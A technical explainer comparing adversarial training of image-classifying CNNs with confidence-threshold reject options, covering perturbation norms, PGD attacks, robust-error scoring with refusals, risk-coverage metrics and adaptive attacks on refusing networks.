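# Can refusing low-confidence inputs replace adversarial training? Reject options and adversarially trained CNNs compared across attack types

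## What adversarial training does and what a reject option adds

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "7". Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the picture and pass the results through many layers, often match people at this task, but they also fail in a way people do not. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a barely perceptible change to a picture can make a network return a wrong label if the change is found by searching for the one that raises the network's error most. A picture changed in this way is called an adversarial example.

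Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data, each with its correct label, so that the network learns to classify them correctly. A reject option lets the classifier return no label when an input looks wrong. Whether a reject option can replace adversarial training depends largely on how it handles attacks that the defender did not prepare for.

Most of these experiments use four sets of labelled images. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels on a side. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) holds colour photographs of digits on houses, 32 pixels on a side. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of the same size in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. ImageNet holds over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, commonly resized to 224 by 224 pixels.

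### How large a change the attacker may make

A computer stores a grey picture as one number per pixel and a colour picture as three, here on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). An attack adds a perturbation δ to those numbers. It needs a limit, because an attacker with no limit could swap the cat for a photograph of a dog, and then "dog" would be correct. That limit is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make in a stated norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the usual family of norms:

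$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Suppose an attacker brightens one grey pixel by 0.3, darkens another by 0.4 and leaves the rest alone.

- L∞ is the largest single change: 0.4.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- L1 is the sum of the changes: 0.7.
- L0 is the number of pixels that differ: 2.

The norms' measurements of a change differ far more on a full-sized image. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. The table compares a faint change to all of these numbers with a drastic change to one pixel. It also lists the attack budgets used on this dataset in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020).

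| | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every number moves by 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.66 | 92.2 | 1,024 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 | 1 |
| Budget in Stutz and colleagues | 0.03 | 2 | 24 | 10 |

The two changes are almost the same size in L2 but very different in the other norms. The faint change fits the L∞ budget and exceeds the L1 and L0 budgets, while the single white pixel fits the L1 and L0 budgets and exceeds the L∞ budget. No change within the L∞ budget of 0.03 can exceed 1.66 in L2, so an attacker with an L2 budget of 2 can make every change the L∞ attacker can, and many more. When a network trained on the L∞ attack fails against this L2 attack, it fails partly because the norm changed and partly because the attacker is stronger. On MNIST the same authors set budgets of 0.3 in L∞ and 3 in L2, which let each attacker make changes the other can't.

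Attacks that allow the same kind of change to an input form an attack family. An attack with a larger budget in the same norm belongs to the same family, but it is still unseen in training for a defence trained on the smaller budget.

### Attacks that pixel norms describe badly

Two pictures that are close in one of these norms look alike, but Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that pictures can look alike without being close. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes nearly every pixel value, yet a person barely notices. Their spatial attacks rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its width.

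Other attacks make visible changes but confine them to one region. In *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018) put a thin coloured border around the picture and leave its content untouched. They compute one border in advance and use it for every picture. Adversarial frames vary widely in how much of the image the attacker can change. In the version that Stutz and colleagues use, the attacker repaints a three-pixel-wide border of a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image, which is 348 of 1,024 pixels, or about a third, whereas the frames in *Sparse-RS* (2020) cover only 3% to 5% of the picture.

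In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues optimised a sticker-like patch over many pictures, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in scenes the attacker had never seen. When they laid a printed copy on a table beside a banana, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) adds attacks that warp the image like rubber, alter it in the frequency space of JPEG compression, or cover parts of it with artificial fog, snow or a striped noise pattern. In the snow attack, for example, the attacker adjusts the snow's intensity and direction until the classifier errs. For these attacks, ε limits quantities such as how far the warp may move each pixel, rather than how much a pixel's brightness may change.

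In one type of attack, the attacker starts with random noise and adjusts it until the network assigns it some label with high confidence. Stutz and colleagues call the resulting images distal adversarial examples. Because no label is correct for such an input, adversarial training in its usual form provides no correct answer for the network to learn, and refusal is the only sensible response.

### Finding the change: projected gradient descent

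The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when a network with weights θ gives the correct label y little probability on picture x. Ordinary training lowers the loss by changing the weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the picture. For an L∞ budget the steps are:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original picture.
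2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which gives for each number the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every number by a small step α in that direction.
4. Project: pull back to the limit any number that has moved more than ε from its original value, and keep all numbers between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

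In symbols, with Π for the projection and S for the set of allowed changes, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write a step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

With a budget of 0.03 and steps of 0.01, a pixel that starts the search at its original value of 0.50 reaches 0.53 after three steps if the gradient keeps pointing upward. A fourth step would take it to 0.54, but the projection returns it to 0.53. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes an older attack, the fast gradient sign method, which needs less computation because it takes only one step, of the full size ε.

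PGD is a search, so it can miss the strongest attack. To test for this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which led them to conjecture that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. This is decent evidence for L∞ attacks on a network that must answer every input. It does not carry over to rotations and shifts, where Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient steps get stuck, so they tried all 775 combinations on a grid instead.

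### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed change to a given picture, for given weights. The defender solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep this loss low on average over pictures. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of pictures against the current network, then updates the weights on the attacked pictures with their original labels. The next batch is attacked using the updated weights. Some trainers attack only half of each batch, which tends to improve accuracy on clean pictures but reduce robustness.

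If the inner maximum in this objective is small enough for an image, no change in S can fool the network on that image, whichever algorithm the attacker uses. PGD only estimates that maximum, so a small estimate is strong evidence of this, but not proof. The defender also has to choose S before training, and the objective has no term for anything outside it. If S contains only L∞ changes of at most 0.03, training doesn't directly constrain the network's behaviour on changes of 0.06, on images with a repainted border, or on noise.

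*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) still describes adversarial training as the dominant way to make networks robust.

### Confidence, thresholds and the reject option

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per label, a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

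Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The classifier returns the top label, and its confidence is the top probability, here 67%.

The simplest reject option compares the classifier's confidence with a threshold. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a rule with a classifier h, a score r and a threshold t: return h(x) if r(x) is at least t, and otherwise return a special symbol for "no label". Here r is the confidence, but it could be any other score, including the output of a separate detector.

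In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the best possible rule for when a classifier should refuse an input. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a penalty of λ. If the top label is correct with probability p, answering has an average penalty of 1 − p, so refusing is better whenever p is below 1 − λ. If λ is 0.2, the classifier should answer only when p is above 80%. This rule is optimal as long as p is the true probability, but an attacker tries to make the network's estimate of p wrong.

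Work on adversarial examples usually sets the threshold another way. The defender takes, say, 1,000 clean pictures that the network classifies correctly and was not trained on, sorts them by confidence, and places the threshold so that only the lowest ten fall below it. This rejects 1% of correctly classified clean inputs, though some papers allow 5%. The calculation uses no attacked pictures, so the threshold itself is not tuned to any attack family.

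*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two grounds for refusing an input. Ambiguity rejection covers inputs that sit between classes, and novelty rejection covers inputs unlike the training data. Ambiguity rejection should catch an adversarial image that has only just crossed the boundary from "cat" to "dog", because the model should give it low confidence. But an attacker with perturbation budget left can push the image further past the boundary, where ambiguity rejection is less likely to catch it.

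### Why wrong answers can come with high confidence

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks in high dimensions. For example, a classifier might decide between two labels by a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, with weights of average size 0.05. Moving every number by 0.03 in the direction that hurts the correct label shifts the sum by 0.03 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.6, which softmax turns into a factor of $e^{4.6}$, about 100, in the odds. Odds of ten to one for the right label then become ten to one for the wrong label. Confidence is 91% both before and after the attack, so a threshold cannot tell the two pictures apart. Random noise of the same size would do very little, because its effects on the sum mostly cancel.

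A classifier can also be confident on inputs that look nothing like a real picture. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, observe that softmax uses the fast-growing exponential function, so modest differences between logits become large differences between probabilities. When they fed random noise to a digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%. They also found that correct answers tend to get higher confidence than mistakes do, so confidence still helps identify mistakes when nobody is attacking.

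Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that, under a mild condition, a ReLU network's confidence in one label approaches 100% as almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor. ReLU units pass positive signals through unchanged and set negative ones to zero, so the network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear, up to a constant, on each. The scaled input eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between logits grow in proportion to the factor. A confidence threshold therefore fails to reject these inputs. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded, but Hein and colleagues note that the same technique can still produce meaningless images that the network classifies with high confidence. They also proved that radial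 basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored points, drift towards equal probabilities far from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues found such units hard to use because they generalise poorly.

### Why refusal might cover attacks nobody trained for

Refusing an attacked image looks easier than labeling it correctly, because the network only has to detect some sign that the image is unusual, not recover what the attacker tried to hide. That sign might be much the same for a border, a patch and a faint L2 pattern, even if the network would have to correct for each differently to label the image.

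Adversarial training teaches a network to give a confident, correct label everywhere within the budget. Stutz and colleagues argue that this goal cannot sensibly be extended to larger changes, because a picture of a 2 can be changed enough to become a picture of a 7 or of nothing at all. Equal probability for every label, however, is a reasonable output between classes, on noise, and at any distance from the training data. A network that learns to lose confidence as a picture moves away from the clean original might therefore continue to do so in directions not covered in training.

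If the network is held fixed, adding a confidence threshold can only remove wrong answers, because every wrong answer that gets through was already wrong without the threshold. But the threshold also refuses some inputs that the network would have labelled correctly.

None of this shows that adversarial inputs will still get low scores when an attacker is trying to raise those scores. The attacker now has to produce a picture that gets both a wrong label and a high score, which is harder, but the arithmetic above suggests it may not be much harder. Sournac and colleagues describe the resulting failure as confident adversarial mistakes that bypass rejection. Whether rejection works against such an attacker depends on the score and has to be tested.

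### Three meanings of "seeing the attack"

Claims that a defence handles unseen attacks are common in this field, and the defences can be trained in quite different ways.

Some defences use no attacked images in training, such as an ordinary network with a confidence threshold or a detector fitted only to clean images. Every attack is new to these defences, including the most routine L∞ attack.

A defence may instead train on one attack family and then face another. "Seen" and "unseen" usually refer to this difference. A network trained on L∞ changes up to 0.03 has seen that family at that budget, while L2 changes, frames, patches and L∞ changes of 0.06 are all unseen.

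A defence can also be trained against an attacker who knows the rejection rule. Standard adversarial training uses changes that lower the probability of the correct label. An attacker who knows about a confidence threshold instead tries to give a wrong label the highest possible probability, and Stutz and colleagues generate their training attacks with that aim. The two methods can allow the same set of changes and differ only in the attacker's goal.

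An attack can be new in one respect and familiar in another. Stutz and colleagues trained their network against the rejection rule, but only within L∞, so an L2 attack with the same goal comes from a new family but has a familiar purpose. If a detector was trained on ordinary PGD images, an L∞ attack aimed at the detector comes from a familiar family but has a new purpose. Judging a claim about unseen attacks therefore requires knowing which family and budget the training used and what the training attacker was trying to achieve.

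## How to score a network that may refuse to answer

A classifier that must answer labels each image correctly or wrongly, so one error rate describes it. A reject option adds a third outcome, and researchers have differed on whether to count a refusal as a success, a failure or something in between. In the example below, the same network under the same attacker has an error of 44%, 46% or 91%, depending on the scoring method.

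The starting point is the standard robust error of a network that must answer. For N test images $x_n$ with correct labels $y_n$, it is

$$\mathrm{RErr} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{1}[f(x_n+\delta)\neq y_n]$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, an image counts as an error if even one allowed change fools the network. The budget also allows no change, so images that the network mislabels when clean count as errors too. Since attacks can miss the worst change, the measured error may be lower than the true one.

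The same formula works for a network that may refuse, with ⊥ as the output for a refusal. But ⊥ is never the correct label, so refusing an attacked image counts as an error, just as mislabelling it does. Most scores for reject options count only some refusals as errors, or none.

### Setting the threshold

Any network can avoid wrong answers by refusing nearly everything, so the rejection threshold has to be set before scoring. Stutz and colleagues follow the usual rule that the network may refuse at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. They set the threshold on the last 1,000 images of each test set and attack the first 1,000. They also tried reading the threshold off an interpolated curve, but this distorted the results near the 99% mark.

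The 1% threshold depends on only about ten images, so sampling error alone could put the refusal rate on new images anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%. The rule also sets no limit on how many misclassified clean images the network can refuse, which is reasonable because a reject option is meant to refuse such images.

### One network, three error rates

Suppose we test a network on 1,000 images. When the images are clean, it accepts 941, labelling 900 correctly and 41 wrongly. It refuses the other 59, of which it would have labelled 9 correctly and 50 wrongly. Those 9 are 1% of the 909 images with a correct top label, so the threshold is set correctly.

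The attacker can turn 360 of the 900 images with accepted correct answers into accepted wrong answers. Of the remaining 540, the attacker can make the network refuse 450, and the other 90 stay correct and accepted whatever the attacker does. Of the 59 images that the network refused when clean, the attacker can get an accepted wrong answer on 30, and the other 29 stay refused under every change.

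Stutz and colleagues score such a network by its confidence-thresholded robust error. With c(x) for the confidence and τ for the threshold, it is

$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon,\;c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau}\mathbb{1}[f(x_n+\delta)\neq y_n]}{\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbb{1}[c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau]}$$

The numerator is the number of images on which some allowed change produces a wrong answer that passes the threshold. The denominator is the number of images on which some allowed change produces any answer that passes, right or wrong. In practice, two checks per image replace the two maxima, one on the clean version and one on the strongest attacked version found. An image that the network refuses when clean but accepts with a wrong label when attacked counts in both the numerator and the denominator. With the threshold at zero, the formula becomes the standard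 robust error.

In the example, the numerator is 360 + 41 + 30 = 431 and the denominator is 900 + 41 + 30 = 971, which gives 44.4%.

A slightly stricter score comes from Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He calls it robust risk with detection, and later work calls it robust error with detection:

$$R^{\mathrm{det}}_\epsilon=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x)\neq y\;\text{ or }\;f(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\big]\Big]$$

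The network succeeds on an image only if it labels the clean version correctly and either refuses or correctly labels each attacked version. Refusing therefore counts as an error only when the image is clean. The example has 360 + 41 + 59 = 460 errors in 1,000 images, an error rate of 46.0%.

The table groups the images by their possible outcomes. Its last column applies the standard robust error, which counts every refusal as an error.

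| Images | When clean | Worst the attacker can do | Thresholded error | Error with detection | Every refusal an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | correct | accepted wrong answer | error | error | error |
| 450 | correct | refusal | no error | no error | error |
| 90 | correct | nothing | no error | no error | no error |
| 41 | wrong | already wrong | error | error | error |
| 30 | refused | accepted wrong answer | error | error | error |
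| 29 | refused | stays refused | left out | error | error |
| Total | | | 431/971 = 44.4% | 460/1,000 = 46.0% | 910/1,000 = 91.0% |

The two lower figures differ only in how they treat the 29 images that the network always refuses. The difference is small here because the threshold keeps clean refusals rare. If a network answered only 100 of the 1,000 images, always refused the other 900 and could be fooled on 2, its thresholded error would be 2%, but its error with detection would be 90.2%. Tramèr requires correct answers on clean images to rule out defences that refuse everything. Stutz and colleagues use the 1% limit for this instead, so their score means little without it.

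Neither figure measures how much the reject option helped. Without the threshold, the example network would misclassify at least 451 images (the 360 plus the 91 clean mistakes) and at most 910. The exact number depends on how it would have labeled the images it refused, which the example doesn't specify. If the number is 451, the reject option slightly increased the error, from 45.1% to 46.0%. A paper that credits its results to refusal should therefore also report the same network's error without the threshold.

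Papers on detectors often report a false positive rate instead, which is the share of attacks that get past the detector. It usually leaves out images that the network misclassified even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, Stutz and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 47.6% for an adversarially trained network whose thresholded robust error was 62.7%. Nearly all of the difference comes from those misclassified clean images. Comparing one paper's false positive rate with another's robust error would therefore make the first paper's results look better than they should.

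### When the attacker wants a refusal

The difference between 46% and 91% comes from the 450 images that the attacker can push into refusal but not into a wrong answer. Whether they matter depends on what happens after a refusal. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), images that the classifier declines go to a radiologist. In such a system, forced refusals would take up radiologists' time and perhaps cause delays, but they would not make the classifier give a wrong diagnosis.

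Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, describe a self-driving car that refuses to classify a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign. The car may not know how to react and may need a human to adjust the speed. An attacker who wants to disrupt traffic can succeed by causing a refusal, which may take a much smaller change to the sign than making the car read "80".

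They object that a network can do well on the earlier scores while refusing images it could easily have labelled correctly. For instance, they found that the confidence-calibrated network of Stutz and colleagues has an error with detection of only 24.5% on MNIST at a budget of 0.4, yet for 99.3% of the digits, some change of 0.02 or less makes it refuse.

Chen and colleagues therefore make the cost of a refusal depend on the size r of the change. It should be highest for a clean image and should never rise as the change grows, because large changes are harder to see through and refusal may then be the best available response. They use two such cost functions, a step and a ramp:

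$$\ell_{\text{step}}(r)=\mathbb{1}[r\le\alpha_0\epsilon]\qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{ramp}}(r)=\Big(1-\frac{r}{\epsilon}\Big)^{t}$$

Under the step, refusing a change of up to a fraction α₀ of the budget is as bad as a wrong answer, and refusing anything larger is free. Under the ramp, the cost falls smoothly from 1 to 0, and a larger t makes it fall sooner. The total robust loss is then the worst cost that the attacker can inflict on an image, averaged over images:

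$$L_\epsilon(f;\ell)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\max\big(\mathbb{1}[f(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}],\;\mathbb{1}[f(x+\delta)=\bot]\;\ell(\|\delta\|)\big)\Big]$$

An accepted wrong answer always receives a penalty of 1. If the attacker can't cause one, their best remaining option is the smallest change that causes a refusal.

Suppose that change is at least 10% of the budget for all 450 refusals in one network and at least 80% in another. Each network's loss is then 0.46 plus 0.45 times the penalty for refusing an input changed by that much.

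| Cost of a refusal | Refusals start at 10% of the budget | Refusals start at 80% of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only (step, α₀ = 0) | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Step, α₀ = 0.05 | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Step, α₀ = 0.1 | 91.0% | 46.0% |
| Ramp, t = 2 | 82.5% | 47.8% |
| Ramp, t = 4 | 75.5% | 46.1% |
| Every refusal costs 1 | 91.0% | 91.0% |

Both networks have the same error with detection and when every refusal counts as an error, although an attacker can disable the first with a change one-eighth the size needed for the second. With the step function, the result can also depend heavily on the cutoff. Moving α₀ from 0.05 to 0.1 raises the first network's result from 46% to 91%.

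Somebody has to choose the cost function, and a network's designer rarely knows how it will be used. For this reason Chen and colleagues recommend publishing a whole curve. For each α between 0 and 1, they compute

$$R_\epsilon(f,\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\alpha\epsilon}\mathbb{1}[f(x+\delta)=\bot]\;\vee\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbb{1}[f(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}]\Big]$$

where ∨ means "or". An image is an error at α if the attacker can force a refusal within the fraction α of the budget, or an accepted wrong answer within the whole of it. At α = 0 this is the error with detection, and at α = 1 it is the standard robust error with refusals as errors. The robustness curve plots one minus this quantity against α. A network that never refuses has a flat curve, because α only affects refusals.

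Anyone can compute their own total robust loss from the published curve. If the refusal cost starts at 1, falls to 0 at the full budget and never rises in between, then, as Chen and colleagues prove,

$$L_\epsilon(f;\ell)=-\int_0^1 R_\epsilon(f,\alpha)\;d\ell(\alpha\epsilon)$$

The loss is a weighted average of the errors along the curve, with the most weight where the refusal cost falls fastest. For a ramp with t = 1, the weights are equal, so the loss is the area under the error curve. For a step, all the weight is at α₀, so the loss is the error at that point.

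The curve has three limits. The penalty for refusing depends only on the size of the change, so refusing a stop sign counts as much as refusing a parking sign. Chen and colleagues leave penalties that vary with the image to future work. The curve also needs a meaningful measure of size. They test only L∞ attacks, where a tenth of the budget is well defined. A tenth of a repainted border is less clear, since the attacker may do anything to those pixels. Finally, the curve describes refusals that an attacker searches for, so a high value at small α does not mean that ordinary camera noise would cause refusals too.

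### Risk and coverage

The scores so far judge a network at one threshold. Research on selective classification, which studies reject options mostly without an attacker, tends to vary the threshold and follow two quantities. Coverage is the share of images that the network accepts, and selective risk is the share of those accepted images that it gets wrong. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, add the generalized risk, which divides the same mistakes by all images:

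$$R(\tau)=\frac{\sum_n \mathbb{1}[f(x_n)\neq y_n]\,\mathbb{1}[c(x_n)\ge\tau]}{\sum_n \mathbb{1}[c(x_n)\ge\tau]}\qquad G(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathbb{1}[f(x_n)\neq y_n]\,\mathbb{1}[c(x_n)\ge\tau]$$

On the example's clean images, coverage is 94.1%, selective risk is 4.4% (41/941), and generalized risk is 4.1% (41/1,000). Selective risk is the chance that a given answer is wrong, so it matters to someone who has just received one. Generalized risk is the chance that the next image leads to an unnoticed mistake, which may matter more to whoever runs the system.

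A stricter threshold usually lowers both risk and coverage, so papers report the two together. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which applies a confidence threshold to scientific questions, gives the risk at coverages of 80% and 90%. Researchers can also fix the risk and measure how many inputs the system can still answer. To summarise all thresholds in one number, they use the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage (AURC) or of generalized risk against coverage (AUGRC). Lower is better for both.

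Traub and colleagues argue against AURC because a few very confident mistakes can dominate it. If the most confident of 1,000 answers is wrong, selective risk is 100% when the network accepts only that answer, 50% when it accepts two, and so on. That mistake adds about eleven times as much to AURC as a mistake at rank 500, but only twice as much to AUGRC. On CIFAR-10, they found a method that had better accuracy and ranked its mistakes better but still scored worse on AURC, largely because of four confident errors out of 446. The most confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets.

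Sournac and colleagues use AUGRC as their main score for both clean and attacked images. Among the adversarial training methods they compare, higher accuracy under attack does not reliably bring a lower AUGRC, so robust accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a network will refuse.

Risk-coverage scores have two weaknesses for judging a defence. First, they average over thresholds that nobody would use, such as those where the network answers only one image in ten. Traub and colleagues suggest measuring the area under the curve only over the relevant coverages, when these are known. Second, the scores use one fixed set of attacked images, whereas an attacker who knows the threshold can choose a different change to an image for each threshold. The robust errors above account for this by taking the maximum over every change.

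### How the area under the ROC curve can mislead

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, also covers all thresholds and has long been popular in detector papers. The ROC curve plots the share of clean images the detector accepts against the share of attacked images it accepts, at every threshold. The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random clean image a higher score than a random attacked one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

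Suppose two hypothetical detectors refuse any image that scores below a threshold. Detector A scores 90% of clean images above every attacked image and the other 10% below every attacked image, so its AUC is 0.90. A threshold that refuses only 1% of clean images falls among the scores of that 10%, below every attacked image, so detector A stops no attacks. Detector B scores 60% of attacked images below every clean image and the other 40% above every clean image. Its AUC is only 0.60, but it stops 60% of attacks at the same clean refusal rate.

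In real networks, a higher AUC can also come with a higher robust error. Stutz and colleagues trained several versions of their defence on SVHN that differed in a single setting. The version with an AUC of 0.74 had a thresholded robust error of 43.0%, while one with an AUC of 0.64 had an error of 32.8%. They leave AUC out of their main results because most of the area comes from thresholds that would refuse an unacceptably large share of good clean images.

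The area under the ROC curve misleads only when the curves cross. Here, the ROC curve measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two equally accurate models, one ROC curve lies above the other everywhere exactly when the same model's risk-coverage curve is better everywhere. The ROC curve still does not show coverage, so readers can't use it to see how many cases would go to a human or another fallback.

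For this second use of AUC, with correct and wrong answers in place of clean and attacked images, Traub and colleagues derive a link to AUGRC:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-\mathrm{AUC})\cdot a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

where a is the accuracy. It gives a way to check what a good AUC is worth under attack. One adversarially trained network in the tests of Sournac and colleagues, which they call IKL-AT, had an accuracy of 55.4% and an AUGRC of 12.27% on images altered by AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. These figures imply an AUC of about 0.91, which sounds excellent. Yet to keep its risk at 5%, the network could answer only 23% of the attacked images.

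### Conditions for a fair comparison

A refusing defence and an adversarially trained network should be compared at the same clean rejection rate. Stutz and colleagues also tested a threshold that refuses 2% of correctly classified clean images instead of 1%. This lowered most errors by only a few percentage points, but it lowered the error of an adversarially trained network on SVHN under L0 attacks from 73.6% to 57.9%. Chen and colleagues allow a rate of 1% on MNIST and 5% on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Comparisons within their paper are fair because every method has the same rate on a given dataset, but their CIFAR-10 figures aren't directly comparable with figures measured at 1%.

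The adversarially trained CNN must also be allowed to refuse. Otherwise, if the rival defence does better, nobody can tell whether its training or its threshold is responsible. Adding a threshold requires no retraining, and both Stutz and colleagues and Chen and colleagues let their adversarially trained networks refuse.

Attack budgets should match in training as well as in testing. On CIFAR-10, Stutz and colleagues test a network that its developers had trained on several norms, with budgets of 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, but they attack it with budgets of 2 and 24. Its errors under these attacks reflect the larger budgets more than new attack families.

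Network size and training data can matter as much as the defence. The CIFAR-10 network of Stutz and colleagues has 4.3 million weights, while one of the adversarially trained networks they compare it with has 46.1 million. They suggest that this may partly explain why the larger network did better on the attacks used to train both. Tramèr points to growing evidence that the amount of training data limits robustness more than computing power does, so a defence trained on extra images may score better for that reason alone.

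Even the choice of data augmentation can change a method's score. Sournac and colleagues keep the architecture, augmentation, training budget and attack budget the same within each comparison and train every network three times. When they changed only the augmentation, one method's accuracy under attack fell from 53.3% to 47.7%, and the three runs with the new augmentation differed widely in accuracy.

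The number of attacked images also limits how precisely error can be measured. Strong attacks are slow, so Stutz and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both attack 1,000 images per dataset. For an error near 50%, the margin is about three percentage points either way, so a lead of one or two points between separately tested networks is not evidence that either defence is better.

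## How to attack a network that may refuse

A weak attack underestimates a network's robust error. Networks that may refuse inputs are especially easy to overrate, because standard attacks do not search for wrong answers that the network would accept.

For these classifiers, standard PGD raises the loss $-\log f_y(x)$, where $f_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct label $y$. This loss does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels. Suppose a network refuses any picture with a confidence below 60%, roughly the threshold that Stutz and colleagues obtained for their SVHN network. An attacker has found two altered versions of a photograph of a "3".

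| Version | "3" | "5" | "8" | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 50% | 49% | 4.6 | refused |
| B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 1.2 | accepted as "5" |

PGD selects version A because its loss is higher, but only version B does any harm. Even an output that gave each of the ten digits 10% would have a loss of 2.3, which is higher than version B's, so PGD would select that over version B too.

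Stutz and colleagues train their confidence-calibrated network to spread its probability evenly over the labels on attacked images. In one test on SVHN, its error under attack was 91.0% without a confidence threshold and 38.5% with one. The attack easily changed the label, but most of the altered images got too little confidence to pass the threshold. An attack on such a network has to directly raise its confidence in the wrong label.

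### Raising confidence in a wrong label

An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the defence, including its rule for refusing. For a confidence threshold, Stutz and colleagues replace the usual loss with the highest probability of any wrong label:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\max_{k\neq y}\; f_k(x+\delta)$$

At each step, the search raises the probability of the most likely wrong label. If the threshold is above 50%, the attack succeeds as soon as that probability reaches the threshold, because a label with more than half of the probability is also the top label.

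The attack's starting point also matters. The usual random start draws the change to each of the picture's 3,072 numbers separately from the allowed range. At least one change almost always lands close to the limit, so nearly every start has an L∞ size of almost ε. Stutz and colleagues instead draw a random direction and then a random size between 0 and ε, which spreads the starts across that range. They also run the attack once from the unchanged picture.

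The attack also uses momentum and backtracking to improve the search. With momentum, each step mostly continues the previous ones, and the new gradient contributes only a tenth. With backtracking, the attack keeps a step only if it raises the objective. Otherwise, it discards the step and divides the step size for that picture by 1.1. Checking each step requires an extra pass through the network, so 200 steps with backtracking take about as much computation as 300 without it. The initial step size is 0.001, a thirtieth of the SVHN budget, and the attack returns the best picture it found instead of the last one.

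The table shows the thresholded error that different versions of this attack found on SVHN, each with a single start.

| Search | Start | Steps | Ordinary adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | clean picture | 300 | 30.8% | 2.6% |
| Momentum | clean picture | 300 | 38.1% | 2.6% |
| Momentum and backtracking | clean picture | 200 | 46.2% | 5.0% |
| Momentum and backtracking | clean picture | 1,000 | 49.9% | 22.8% |
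| Momentum and backtracking | clean picture | 2,000 | 50.1% | 23.3% |
| Momentum and backtracking | random | 2,000 | 51.8% | 5.2% |
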